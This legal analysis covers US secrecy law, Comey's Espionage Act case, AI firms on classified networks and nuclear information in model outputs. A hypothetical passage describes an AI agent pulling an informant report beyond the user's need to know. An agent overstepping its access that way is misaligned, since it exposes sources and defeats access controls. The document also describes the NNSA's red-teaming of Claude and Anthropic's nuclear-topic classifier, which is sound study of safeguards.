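Comey, who had announced the decision on Clinton, was charged under the Espionage Act in October 2026. The case concerns a *New York Times* article of 5 October 2016. The day before, Reuters had reported that Yahoo had built software to search all its customers' incoming emails for information that American intelligence wanted. Prosecutors allege that Comey thought parts of the Reuters report were wrong and told FBI staff to discuss the errors with a *Times* reporter, and "thereby illegally transferred classified information", according to ABC News' *Attorneys for James Comey return to court to fight DOJ's efforts* (2026).

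The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* sets out the two counts against Comey, one for communicating defence information and one for conspiring with unnamed people. Each carries up to ten years in prison. Comey denies wrongdoing. His lawyers point out that both counts depend on something another person told the reporter, and that investigators looked into the matter in 2017 and 2019 and decided against charges.

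Section 793 also covers a person who causes a communication, so Comey would not have a defence merely because someone else did the talking. Prosecutors would still have to prove what he knew. If staff passed on the information by word of mouth, the "reason to believe" test applies. Prosecutors would also have to prove that he acted willfully, which may be harder for an FBI director than for a junior employee. Obama's order on classification lets some senior officials declassify their own agency's information. If Comey honestly thought he could approve the conversation, he did not knowingly break the law, even if he was mistaken about his authority.

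### Charging without a grand jury

On the last day of the ten-year time limit, prosecutors filed a *criminal information*, a list of charges that a prosecutor signs without a grand jury's approval. The Fifth Amendment requires a grand jury's indictment for serious federal crimes, so prosecutors normally use an information when a defendant has given up that right and intends to plead guilty. Comey had not given up the right and did not intend to plead guilty. The Justice Department said it had filed the document to keep the time limit from running out, which it called "a widely recognized practice".

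Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who served in the Justice Department under President George W. Bush, argues in *DOJ’s Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser* (2026) that the filing did not meet the ten-year time limit. The general time limit for federal crimes is five years, and prosecutors meet it if "the indictment is found or the information is instituted". Courts of appeals have let them stop that clock with an information. The ten-year limit comes from a 1950 law on internal security, which mentions only an indictment. The department argues that the 1950 law changed the length of the period but kept the general rule on how to meet it. Goldsmith replies that the general rule does not apply where another law "expressly" provides otherwise, and that the 1950 law does so.

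His reading fits the wording better. The general statute already mentioned both kinds of document in 1950, so Congress could have used the broader wording but did not. However, no appeals court seems to have decided the point for the ten-year limit, and lawyers interviewed for Law360's *DOJ's New Comey Case May Get Stuck In Procedural Weeds* called it an "open legal question".

The answer matters even if prosecutors later obtain an indictment. Another federal statute generally gives them six more months to indict after a judge dismisses an information, but not if the judge dismissed it because it was filed too late.

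Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee in Washington, unsealed the case on 26 October and heard the motion to dismiss it four days later, but did not decide whether the prosecution was in time. He put off the decision because prosecutors said they were presenting evidence to a grand jury, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. judge puts off decision in Comey case* (2026). He had pressed Comey's lawyers on why he should rule at that stage, and Deese's *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid* (2026) quotes him asking "Why are we doing this?" He also doubted that an indictment was certain, since grand juries in Washington had repeatedly refused charges in political cases, and warned the government against arresting Comey in a "dawn raid".

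At the same hearing, prosecutor Dustin Farahnak said investigators had found evidence of relevant conduct as late as April 2017. If so, the government would have about six more months to charge Comey (Mallin and Charalambous, 2026, *Judge hears arguments over James Comey's request*). The later date would help the conspiracy count most, because the limitation period for conspiracy runs from the last act that advanced it. It would do little for a charge based on a disclosure that was complete on 5 October 2016. Evidence that people later tried to hide the leak would not be enough either, because the Supreme Court has held that covering up a finished conspiracy does not ordinarily prolong it.

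### Is the charging selective?

Critics of the recent cases point first to Trump's public demand in September 2025 that the Justice Department act "now" against Comey and other opponents. The department has since tried to prosecute Comey three times in 13 months. A judge dismissed the first case, which concerned testimony to Congress, because the prosecutor who obtained the indictment had no valid appointment. The second, over a photograph of seashells that prosecutors call a threat to the president, is still pending. Goldsmith calls the third "so obviously a sham" and notes that neither the local US attorney nor the department's national security division filed it.

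Critics can also point to people the Justice Department did not pursue. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent details of imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group chat on a commercial messaging app that mistakenly included a journalist. Attorney General Pam Bondi suggested within days that a criminal investigation was unlikely. Judges have begun to voice similar suspicions in cases outside the Espionage Act. Lucas (2026), in *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials*, reports that one judge accused the department of "weaponization" in November 2026 when he threw out charges against former FBI officials over their handling of inquiries into Hunter Biden.

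Bolton's case is the other side's best evidence. The investigation began before Trump returned to office, Bolton admitted the offence, and a judge appointed by President Obama thought it deserved prison. Trump's supporters add that the selectivity began under the previous administration, which prosecuted Trump for retention but did not prosecute Biden. Hur's answer was that Trump refused to give papers back, while Biden returned them. That difference is real, but it also counts against the idea that every senior official who takes secrets home should expect the same treatment.

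The two prosecutions should therefore be judged differently. Bolton's conduct was serious by the standards that the department applied to lesser-known people, regardless of what Trump wanted. The comparison with Petraeus is more awkward, because he was treated leniently. The case against Comey rests on a single conversation ten years ago that two earlier teams of investigators had declined to pursue, and the department brought it after the president had asked for Comey to be prosecuted.

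A defendant who believes prosecutors singled him out faces a demanding test under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). He must show that they acted from an improper motive and that they left similar people uncharged. Senior officials and the prosecutors who oppose them can usually find differences between cases, such as how many documents were involved, how secret they were or how quickly someone returned them. Comey could also argue that the charges are vindictive, meaning the government brought them to punish him for exercising a right such as free speech. Trump's public statements would matter more to that claim than any comparison with Clinton or Petraeus.

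## AI companies working inside classified systems

Since 2024 several AI companies have joined the contractors that work on the government's classified networks. Their engineers need clearances, as Morison and Teixeira did, and face the same criminal statutes. But these companies also bring in model weights and agents, which Congress did not have in mind when it wrote those statutes. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine its outputs. Agents are AI programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

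### Who is on the classified networks

Anthropic was the first AI company to work inside classified systems. Its model Claude reached classified networks through a partnership with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for military use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing the department. Many are heavily redacted, and of the contracts, only OpenAI's concerns a classified deployment.

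Early in 2026 the department asked the companies to permit "all lawful" uses of their models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human control. The resulting dispute is about these terms of use, not about how Anthropic handled secrets. At the end of February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which in practice stops defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic that summer. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, which heard a parallel challenge, upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, 17 former officials urged the full court to rehear the case.

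Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

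OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Department of War on 27 February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety software, and cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside government staff. On 1 May the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which holds information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, which is for more sensitive systems, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). In July a letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in these contracts.

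Some of the work takes place at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*.

### Training on secret reports

When a user gives a model a classified report to summarise, the model's weights stay the same. Training the model on the report changes the weights, which may then retain some of the report's contents.

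In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, says that a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intended to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes a similar sequence, in which a model learns military language from unclassified text before it trains on classified material in a system cut off from the internet.

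As of early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor any of the companies appears to have announced that training on classified data had begun. Facilities that could support such training are in development. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos set out plans for an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT, which is used for unclassified work, does not train on its users' data.

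### How a company gets access

Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the security rules for contractors. A company cannot apply for access itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it because a particular contract requires access to classified information. Officials then examine who owns and controls the company, since foreign influence can disqualify it unless it accepts measures to contain that influence. The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of detecting insider threats must all hold clearances at the same level as the company's own.

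Even at a cleared company, each engineer who handles classified information needs a personal clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The government must approve any company computer system before it processes classified information, and the company must report losses, suspected leaks and troubling information about its cleared staff. A company that breaks these rules can lose its clearance and the contract that depends on it, even if nobody has committed a crime.

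Contractors cannot classify new information, but they must carry existing markings over to anything they produce from classified sources. Obama's executive order on classification says this includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. Weights trained on Secret reports arguably fit that description, so the safe course is to mark them Secret unless the government decides otherwise.

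The contract has to specify who owns the weights, because government ownership of the reports does not settle the question. The weights combine the company's general model with whatever it has learned from the reports. Section 793 of the Espionage Act protects national defence information whoever owns it, so a company could own the weights outright and still have no right to move them.

### An engineer copies the weights

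Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance helps train her company's model on thousands of Secret intelligence reports, in a data centre with no internet connection. The model has a fault, and she wants to look for it on the company's faster machines. She copies the weights to a portable drive and loads them onto an ordinary company server, where several hundred colleagues without clearances could open the file, though none of them does.

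No court is known to have ruled on whether the secrecy statutes cover model weights, so the discussion of weights below is inferred from cases about papers, tapes and conversations.

Under *Gorin*, a jury decides whether something relates to the national defence. The reports would almost certainly qualify. The weights are harder to assess because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read. But researchers have repeatedly made language models reproduce passages of their training text, so someone who took the weights might recover parts of the reports. Even a model that never repeats a sentence could answer questions from what it has learned, such as where a rival navy repairs its submarines.

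Courts that follow *Morison* also require potential damage. Prosecutors would struggle to prove this if the model had learned little more from its training than how to lay out a briefing, so a trial could depend on expert evidence about how much an outsider could extract from the file.

Whether the weights count as a document or only as "information" affects what prosecutors must prove. If they are only information, prosecutors must meet the "reason to believe" test as well as prove willfulness. The statute's list of physical items includes "model", but Congress was thinking of objects such as a scale model of a ship.

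Prosecutors have long treated computer files as items on that list. Wen Ho Lee pleaded guilty to keeping a tape, though a plea sets no precedent. The holder can return or delete weights on a drive, like Lee's files and unlike a memory. But Edgar and Schmidt would have extended "document" only as far as a word-for-word copy, and weights are not a word-for-word copy of the reports. The better view is probably that the file is a document, because the retention offence covers things a person can hand back. A careful prosecutor would also prove "reason to believe". That should not be difficult if the employee was trained and knew the reports were Secret, unless she honestly thought that training the model had reduced them to harmless numbers.

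The engineer holds the weights lawfully inside the data centre because her job requires her to work on them. Her authority probably does not cover keeping them on an unclassified server, so prosecutors would likely charge her as an unauthorised holder under section 793(e). She could argue that she held them lawfully throughout. If a court agreed, section 793(d) would apply, and she would commit the retention offence only if she refused an official's demand for the file.

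A charge of communicating the weights would be weaker. She put them where uncleared colleagues could find them, but she did not send them to anyone, and nobody opened them.

An employee who moves model weights to fix a fault acts willfully if she knows that they are Secret and that she is not allowed to move them. Under *Morison*, her motive is irrelevant. She does not act willfully if nobody marked the file and she honestly believes that weights are unclassified, or if her manager wrongly told her that the security officer had approved the transfer. A company that marks its weights and explains the rule in training therefore protects the secret and makes an employee's guilt easier to prove.

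An honest but reckless engineer might still be charged with gross negligence under section 793(f), whose wording on material removed from its proper place fits the example well. But prosecutors would probably not bring that charge if they read the provision as narrowly as they did in Hillary Clinton's case.

Section 1924, the milder offence to which Petraeus pleaded guilty, may suit these facts better than any part of section 793, because it covers "documents or materials" containing classified information. Prosecutors could rely on the word "materials" to avoid most of the argument about what weights are. They would still have to show that the weights contain classified information, and that the engineer knew she was removing it without permission and meant to keep it on the company's server.

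If the training data had come from a weapons laboratory, the weights might contain Restricted Data, but the Atomic Energy Act would add little to an engineer's liability. An engineer looking for a software fault would not meet the "intent" or "reason to believe" requirements of the Act's serious offences. Section 2277, the insider offence that carries only a fine, applies only if she knowingly communicated the data to someone.

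### When the company is guilty too

Under a settled general rule, federal courts hold a company criminally liable for what an employee does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that one of its managers had paid. A company can be liable even if it had banned the conduct. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction although its purchasing agent had disobeyed instructions.

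The Espionage Act applies to "whoever" commits an offence, a word that the U.S. Code defines to include companies. Because the engineer was doing the company's work on the company's server, the company could be guilty of the same offence if she acted willfully, even if its managers knew nothing and had forbidden such transfers. If she had copied the weights to sell them to a foreign government, she would have been acting for herself, and the company would have a good defence.

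Applying these rules to model weights is again an inference, and prosecutors have seldom pursued companies over defence secrets of any kind. In 1989 Boeing pleaded guilty to charges under the law protecting government property, over secret Pentagon planning documents that an employee had obtained.

The law is less clear when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. One engineer may know that the weights came from Secret reports, while another knows only that a file of weights is on an open server. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Boston let a jury combine what a bank's employees knew. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington rejected that approach in a civil fraud case against SAIC, a defence contractor. Combining employees' knowledge is an especially poor way to show willfulness, because two people who each know half the facts have not together decided to break the law.

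Once its security staff found the file, the company would knowingly have Secret material on an unapproved server. If managers left it there to avoid embarrassment or delay, prosecutors could charge the company with its own willful retention under section 793(e), whatever the engineer had believed. The company could protect itself by reporting the file promptly, which Part 117 requires anyway.

A convicted company faces a fine of up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. Losing its clearance would probably cost a large AI company more than the fine.

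### An agent opens files that nobody asked for

Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance asks an AI agent for a briefing on a foreign port. The agent uses an account that can open everything on the network up to Secret. It finds a report about an informant in the port authority, which the analyst has no need to know about, and includes the details in the briefing. The analyst did not ask for them, and the administrators who set up the account did not expect this.

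It is hard to tell how often agents have this much freedom on classified networks. The department was teaching sailors to build agents in July 2026, but that September Vincent quoted an official who said he could not build any on its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. Companies that adapt AI for government use are familiar with the underlying risk, and in April Fortune (2026) described them as trying to stop these tools from exposing information to the wrong people.

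The analyst's briefing breaks the classification rules because nobody had determined that he needed the report. The breach arguably began when the administrators gave the agent an unrestricted account on the analyst's behalf, since Obama's executive order counts even the opportunity to see classified information as access. Officials can discipline people for negligent breaches, so they would not have to show that anyone intended it.

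It is hard to find a defendant with the guilty state of mind that a criminal charge requires. The agent cannot be a defendant, because "whoever" covers people and organisations but not software. The analyst did not seek the report, so the offences of obtaining defence information do not apply to him. The computer-access statute does not apply either, because it also requires knowing or intentional access, and the agent used an account that was open to it. The administrators were at most careless, and gross negligence under section 793(f) requires much more than a badly chosen setting. The company has no guilty employee whose crime a court could attribute to it.

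People can become guilty later. If the analyst realises what he has received and keeps a copy because it is interesting, he may be willfully retaining it. If administrators learn that the agent regularly delivers such reports and leave the account unchanged, a charge of gross negligence becomes more plausible. An employee who tells the agent to collect every report on Iran for a foreign buyer is as guilty as one who opens the files himself, because federal law treats a person who willfully causes a crime as having committed it.

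The difficult cases are neither accidental nor planned. For example, an analyst might give an AI agent a vague instruction while suspecting that it will retrieve more than he is allowed to see. The Supreme Court has held that a person who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it. Prosecutors could use that rule to prove that the analyst knew what the agent would retrieve. The rule is less certain to prove willfulness, which requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful.

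Congress could make companies liable without proof of knowledge, but courts since *Gorin* have relied on that requirement to uphold the Espionage Act. It would also be unjust to imprison someone for an accident that nobody foresaw. There is a stronger case for civil penalties on companies that give AI agents wider access than the people using them have, since a company might otherwise save money by leaving permissions loose. Part 117 already lets the government withdraw a clearance for poor security, but officials may hesitate to do so when the military depends on the company's model.

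A model that refuses doubtful requests could be another safeguard, but what the Pentagon wants is disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a released contract document sought "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and the final agreement omits the phrase. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation.

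AI agents may also make it harder to prosecute people who do intend to leak. Access logs helped to convict Teixeira and are central to the case against Brinksman, because a search outside someone's duties suggests a motive. If an agent made the search, the log may show only that the software searched broadly. Investigators would need a record of what the user asked the agent to do, as well as the files opened under the user's name.

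Classification markings could similarly lose some of their value as evidence. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme to manage classification with AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Judges have let juries infer from a Secret marking that a trained employee knew disclosure could do harm, partly because an official had judged that it could. If software chose the marking and no official checked it, a defendant would have a better argument that the marking proved little.

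## AI models that produce nuclear weapons information

The engineer who copied her company's model weights was at legal risk because the model had been trained on Secret reports. Under the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act, a company might also break the law with a model trained only on public text.

Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton University, argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact came from a public source. They also argue that if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. No court is known to have ruled on either claim.

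### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

The wording of the Atomic Energy Act gives good support to the claim that a model's answers can be Restricted Data, because the definition does not depend on who or what produced the data. In *The Progressive*'s case, Judge Warren accepted that a writer could reveal a secret partly by combining public facts, and language models constantly combine public facts.

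Some evidence suggests that AI models can produce controlled defence information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests that the Law Reform Institute ran with an expert on the rules for exporting military technology. The testers asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, and they kept the categories secret. Export rules are also separate from the Atomic Energy Act, so the tests did not directly show whether models can produce Restricted Data.

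Much of the nuclear physics that a model can reproduce is outside the definition of Restricted Data because officials declassified it long ago. Wrong answers are a harder problem because the definition does not require data to be correct, and a model can confidently describe a weapon that would never work. A jury would probably not regard a useless design as a secret, but the government could not show that a design was accurate without confirming it to everyone in the courtroom.

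The Energy Department's procedure for private work is poorly suited to AI. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1045.90* leaves each decision to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, who cannot delegate it. That works for one manuscript or one company's research on centrifuges, but a popular model constantly generates new answers, and neither official could review each one. The Secretary could perhaps issue a single decision covering a type of answer or a whole file of weights, though the regulation does not explicitly provide for this. A developer cannot treat the absence of a decision as permission.

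### Who communicates the answer?

The main offence, in section 2274 of the U.S. Code, applies to "whoever" has possession of, access to or control over Restricted Data and passes it to someone else. Prosecutors would have to charge a person or a company rather than the model, as they would with AI agents.

A user who asks a model a question and reads the answer acquires information rather than communicating it. Under section 2275, acquisition is a crime only if the user intends to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. A student who asks about warheads out of curiosity does not meet that test, however good the answer is. Someone who asks on behalf of a foreign weapons programme does, and could be guilty of an attempt even if the model refused. If the student posts the answer online, he has communicated it, and his liability then depends on what he had reason to believe others would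 do with it.

The case against the company is clearer for a closed model, which runs on servers the company controls. The same question arises under export rules, which hold the "exporter" responsible, because it is not obvious who that is when someone in China queries an American model. Just Security concludes that the exporter should be the company that developed the model and gave the user access, since that company decides whom to screen and what to block.

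This reasoning applies fairly well to the word "transmits" in section 2274, because the company's servers send the answer. It applies less well to the requirement that the defendant already have the data, because nobody at the company has seen the answer before the user asks, and it may not exist as text anywhere. Prosecutors could reply that the company controls the system that produces it. The laws differ more in what they require of the company's state of mind. Civil export penalties do not depend on fault, so a company may be liable even if a user tricked its model. The communication offences in the Atomic Energy Act all require intent, knowledge or reason to believe.

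AI companies that work for the government face an additional legal risk because they count as insiders under section 2277, whose wording does not require the data to have come from their government contract. If such a company learned that its model was giving users Restricted Data and left it running, prosecutors could argue that the company was knowingly communicating the data. But the offence carries only a small fine, which would matter little to a large AI developer.

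### Openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people run the model on their own machines, and the developer plays no part in producing its answers. To convict the developer under section 2274, prosecutors would therefore have to show that the weights themselves are information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data", and that publishing them communicated that information.

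Zhang and Henderson suggest that whether a model's weights are born secret depends on whether anything stops the model from revealing nuclear weapons information. If a company can filter a closed model's answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. The weights may be born secret too if anyone can download them, because filtering is then extremely difficult.

That is a sensible way to rank the risks, but it does not fit the statute well. A warhead drawing is still Restricted Data when it is locked in a safe. Similarly, if a model's weights contain a restricted design, they contain it whether they are on the company's own server or a public website. Filters affect whether the company has communicated the design, which is a separate part of the offence. On a strict reading, a company could therefore unknowingly hold Restricted Data from the day training finished, though merely holding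 it would not be a crime under the Act.

It also matters how the information got into the weights. A model that has memorised a restricted passage and can recite it is much like a document in an unusual format, while a model that could work out the same information only through a long chain of reasoning is more like a trained physicist. Nobody thinks a physicist is Restricted Data because she could design a bomb. Zhang and Henderson want the government to evaluate both open models with embedded secrets and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research. They acknowledge that the second kind raises the question of when combining information makes it classified. The statute leaves that question open. The comparison with a physicist suggests that the ability to produce a secret is different from the secret itself, and that a court should not find Restricted Data until the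 model has actually produced an answer.

### Do risk warnings supply "reason to believe"?

AI developers often warn in public that their models could become dangerous, which might help prosecutors meet the "will be utilized" test in section 2274(b). Zhang and Henderson quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic recalled an earlier warning that frontier models might pose real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks within two to three years, and added that "we believe we are now substantially closer to such risks". Zhang and Henderson think the government could use such statements against a developer, particularly if a court followed Warren in more or less assuming the publisher's state of mind.

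A general warning proves much less than the statute requires. Anthropic's statement covered several kinds of weapon as well as hacking, and said models "might" pose risks. Prosecutors would have to show reason to believe that the particular nuclear data the company's model disclosed would be used for harm or foreign advantage. A criminal conviction would also require stronger proof than Warren needed to grant a preliminary injunction.

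Specific warnings would be far more damaging to the company. Government testers might tell it that its new model correctly answers a restricted question about warheads, and that they know of foreign programmes looking for that answer. If the company published the weights anyway, it would be in much the same position as the editors of *The Progressive* after officials warned them by telephone.

Courts also have a policy reason to give general warnings little weight. If these warnings counted heavily, the most candid companies would face the greatest legal risk, and lawyers would advise other companies to publish nothing. The public and the government would then know less about the models.

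An injunction under section 2280 seems more likely than a prosecution, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Zhang and Henderson add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use a subpoena to examine a suspect model's outputs.

They also argue that the Act may prevent states from regulating nuclear risks from AI. Their example is California's SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. They say the Act has no clause that preserves other laws, but section 2279 preserves the "applicable provisions of any other laws". A court might read that phrase as referring only to federal laws, though the question is at least open.

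### Testing for answers that officials cannot reveal

To obey the law, a developer has to find out whether its model gives restricted answers. It therefore needs to know which answers are restricted, but officials are not allowed to tell anyone who lacks a clearance and a need to know.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a report on the o1 model's safety tests, says that the company used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear and radiological weapons evaluation. This limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. OpenAI believed that the model, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully help anyone build such a weapon, but noted that the limits on its testing also limited this judgement. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's involvement.

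The company cannot check a doubtful answer with officials because of the department's "no comment" policy. Testing also carries legal risks. An employee who gets a model to produce an accurate weapon design may have put Restricted Data on an ordinary company server. If she describes the design in a report to colleagues, she has communicated it. She would not be guilty under section 2274 without the required intent or belief, but if she realised what the material was and kept it, prosecutors could consider the retention offence in section 793(e) of the Espionage Act.

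Security clearances solve only part of the problem, because a cleared employee could learn which answers are restricted but could not write them into a filter that runs on unclassified servers and that uncleared engineers maintain. Even a detailed list of forbidden topics might show an outsider where to look. Large companies can discuss this with officials in private. Zhang and Henderson point out that smaller developers cannot, and ask the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions and a clear process for getting a model evaluated.

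### Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, found a partial way around the difficulty with Anthropic. In work that began in April 2024, Anthropic gave the government its model, Claude, so that the government did not have to give Anthropic the secrets. NNSA staff spent about a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous answers from Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the partnership was looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in Top Secret environments.

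The NNSA then listed signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones.

Checking the classifier raised a second secrecy problem, because Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. So it generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked each label. They repeated this several times. In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall.

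These figures come from too few harmless prompts to show reliably how often the classifier flags harmless conversations. All the errors were missed weapons queries, so the percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, which would leave only about 80 harmless prompts in a test of 300. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to 4 per cent of harmless prompts over the long run, and almost all conversations in real use are harmless. When Anthropic applied the classifier to a share of Claude's actual traffic, it flagged some innocent conversations, including some about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified those as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

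The classifier has limits as a legal safeguard. It classifies conversations by their apparent topic and cannot determine whether an answer is Restricted Data. If a restricted answer got through, the classifier would help Anthropic show good faith. It would not help a developer that publishes its model's weights, because users could run the model without the classifier. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA.

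Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, with a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there are no secrets for the classifier to protect. Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, reported that Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is meant to address future risks before they arise.

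Khlaaf's argument about training data is too simple, because a model might be able to derive a secret from public material without having been trained on the secret itself. That possibility is the basis of the born-secret problem, and the tests on military technology suggest that models can already do something similar in other fields. Her charge of theatre is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic published the classifier's scores but not what the NNSA's testers got out of Claude. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the classifier blocks a real danger or a hypothetical one, and they may never be able to, because the findings may themselves be classified.

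### The 2024 memorandum and its repeal

President Biden tried to make this kind of testing routine in October 2024 with a national security memorandum, NSM-25. It gave the Commerce Department the lead on testing AI models for most dangers but assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department. The memorandum told the Energy Department to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, working mainly through the NNSA (White House, 2024). The department was to have facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data". The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described the job as leading these tests for the whole government.

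Biden also gave the department 180 days to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, and required it to finish within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model. It had to test the model unmodified and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more capable. The second test matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

At least once a year, the department had to report to the president on whether corrective action was needed, including steps to "prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act. Biden thus treated disclosure of Restricted Data by a commercial model as possible, though he did not say that it had happened or that a developer would be guilty if it did.

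On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum, along with the guidance issued under it. The White House's replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. Its public text contains no order to test models for nuclear risks. It tells the Energy Department and other agencies to partner with willing companies to protect advanced AI, which may include joint exercises that attack models to find weaknesses. Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain an order to test models for nuclear risks.

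A separate executive order from the same month set up a classified assessment of AI models before release, but that assessment measures the models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The repeal affected officials more than companies. Biden's memorandum described the classified testing as voluntary, so developers never had to submit their models. The Energy Department lost a public duty to test them and report the results. It can still test models from companies that agree, and it keeps its powers under the Atomic Energy Act because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

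### First Amendment limits

Some people who worry about advanced AI want the government to classify AI research itself, as Congress did with nuclear research in 1946. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour restricting dangerous AI and treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but they expect such restrictions to face serious difficulty in court.

Some argue that no agency now has the power to classify AI research. The president's order on classification does not cover purely private work, and the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance. Congress would have to pass a new law to grant that power.

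Such a law would then be subject to the rule against prior restraint. Publishing a better training method is speech, especially when a university researcher does it. To stop her in court, the government would have to meet the test of irreparable damage that Justice Stewart set out in the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher point out that in the nuclear cases the government could rely on what bombs had already done, while for AI it had only predictions. They think a classification scheme would survive only where the government had hard evidence of the danger.

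A rule about a model's answers might be easier to defend. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give a model speech rights of its own, but they expect courts to protect people who use one to express themselves, and perhaps also people who want to read what it writes. A ban on answers about nuclear weapons singles out a topic, so the government would normally have to show that the ban serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. The Supreme Court accepted such a justification in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). It upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Under that decision, a narrow ban on detailed help with building nuclear weapons would have a good chance of being upheld. The chance would be much lower for a ban on everything in the Atomic Energy Act's phrase "all data", since it could cover coursework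 on reactors.

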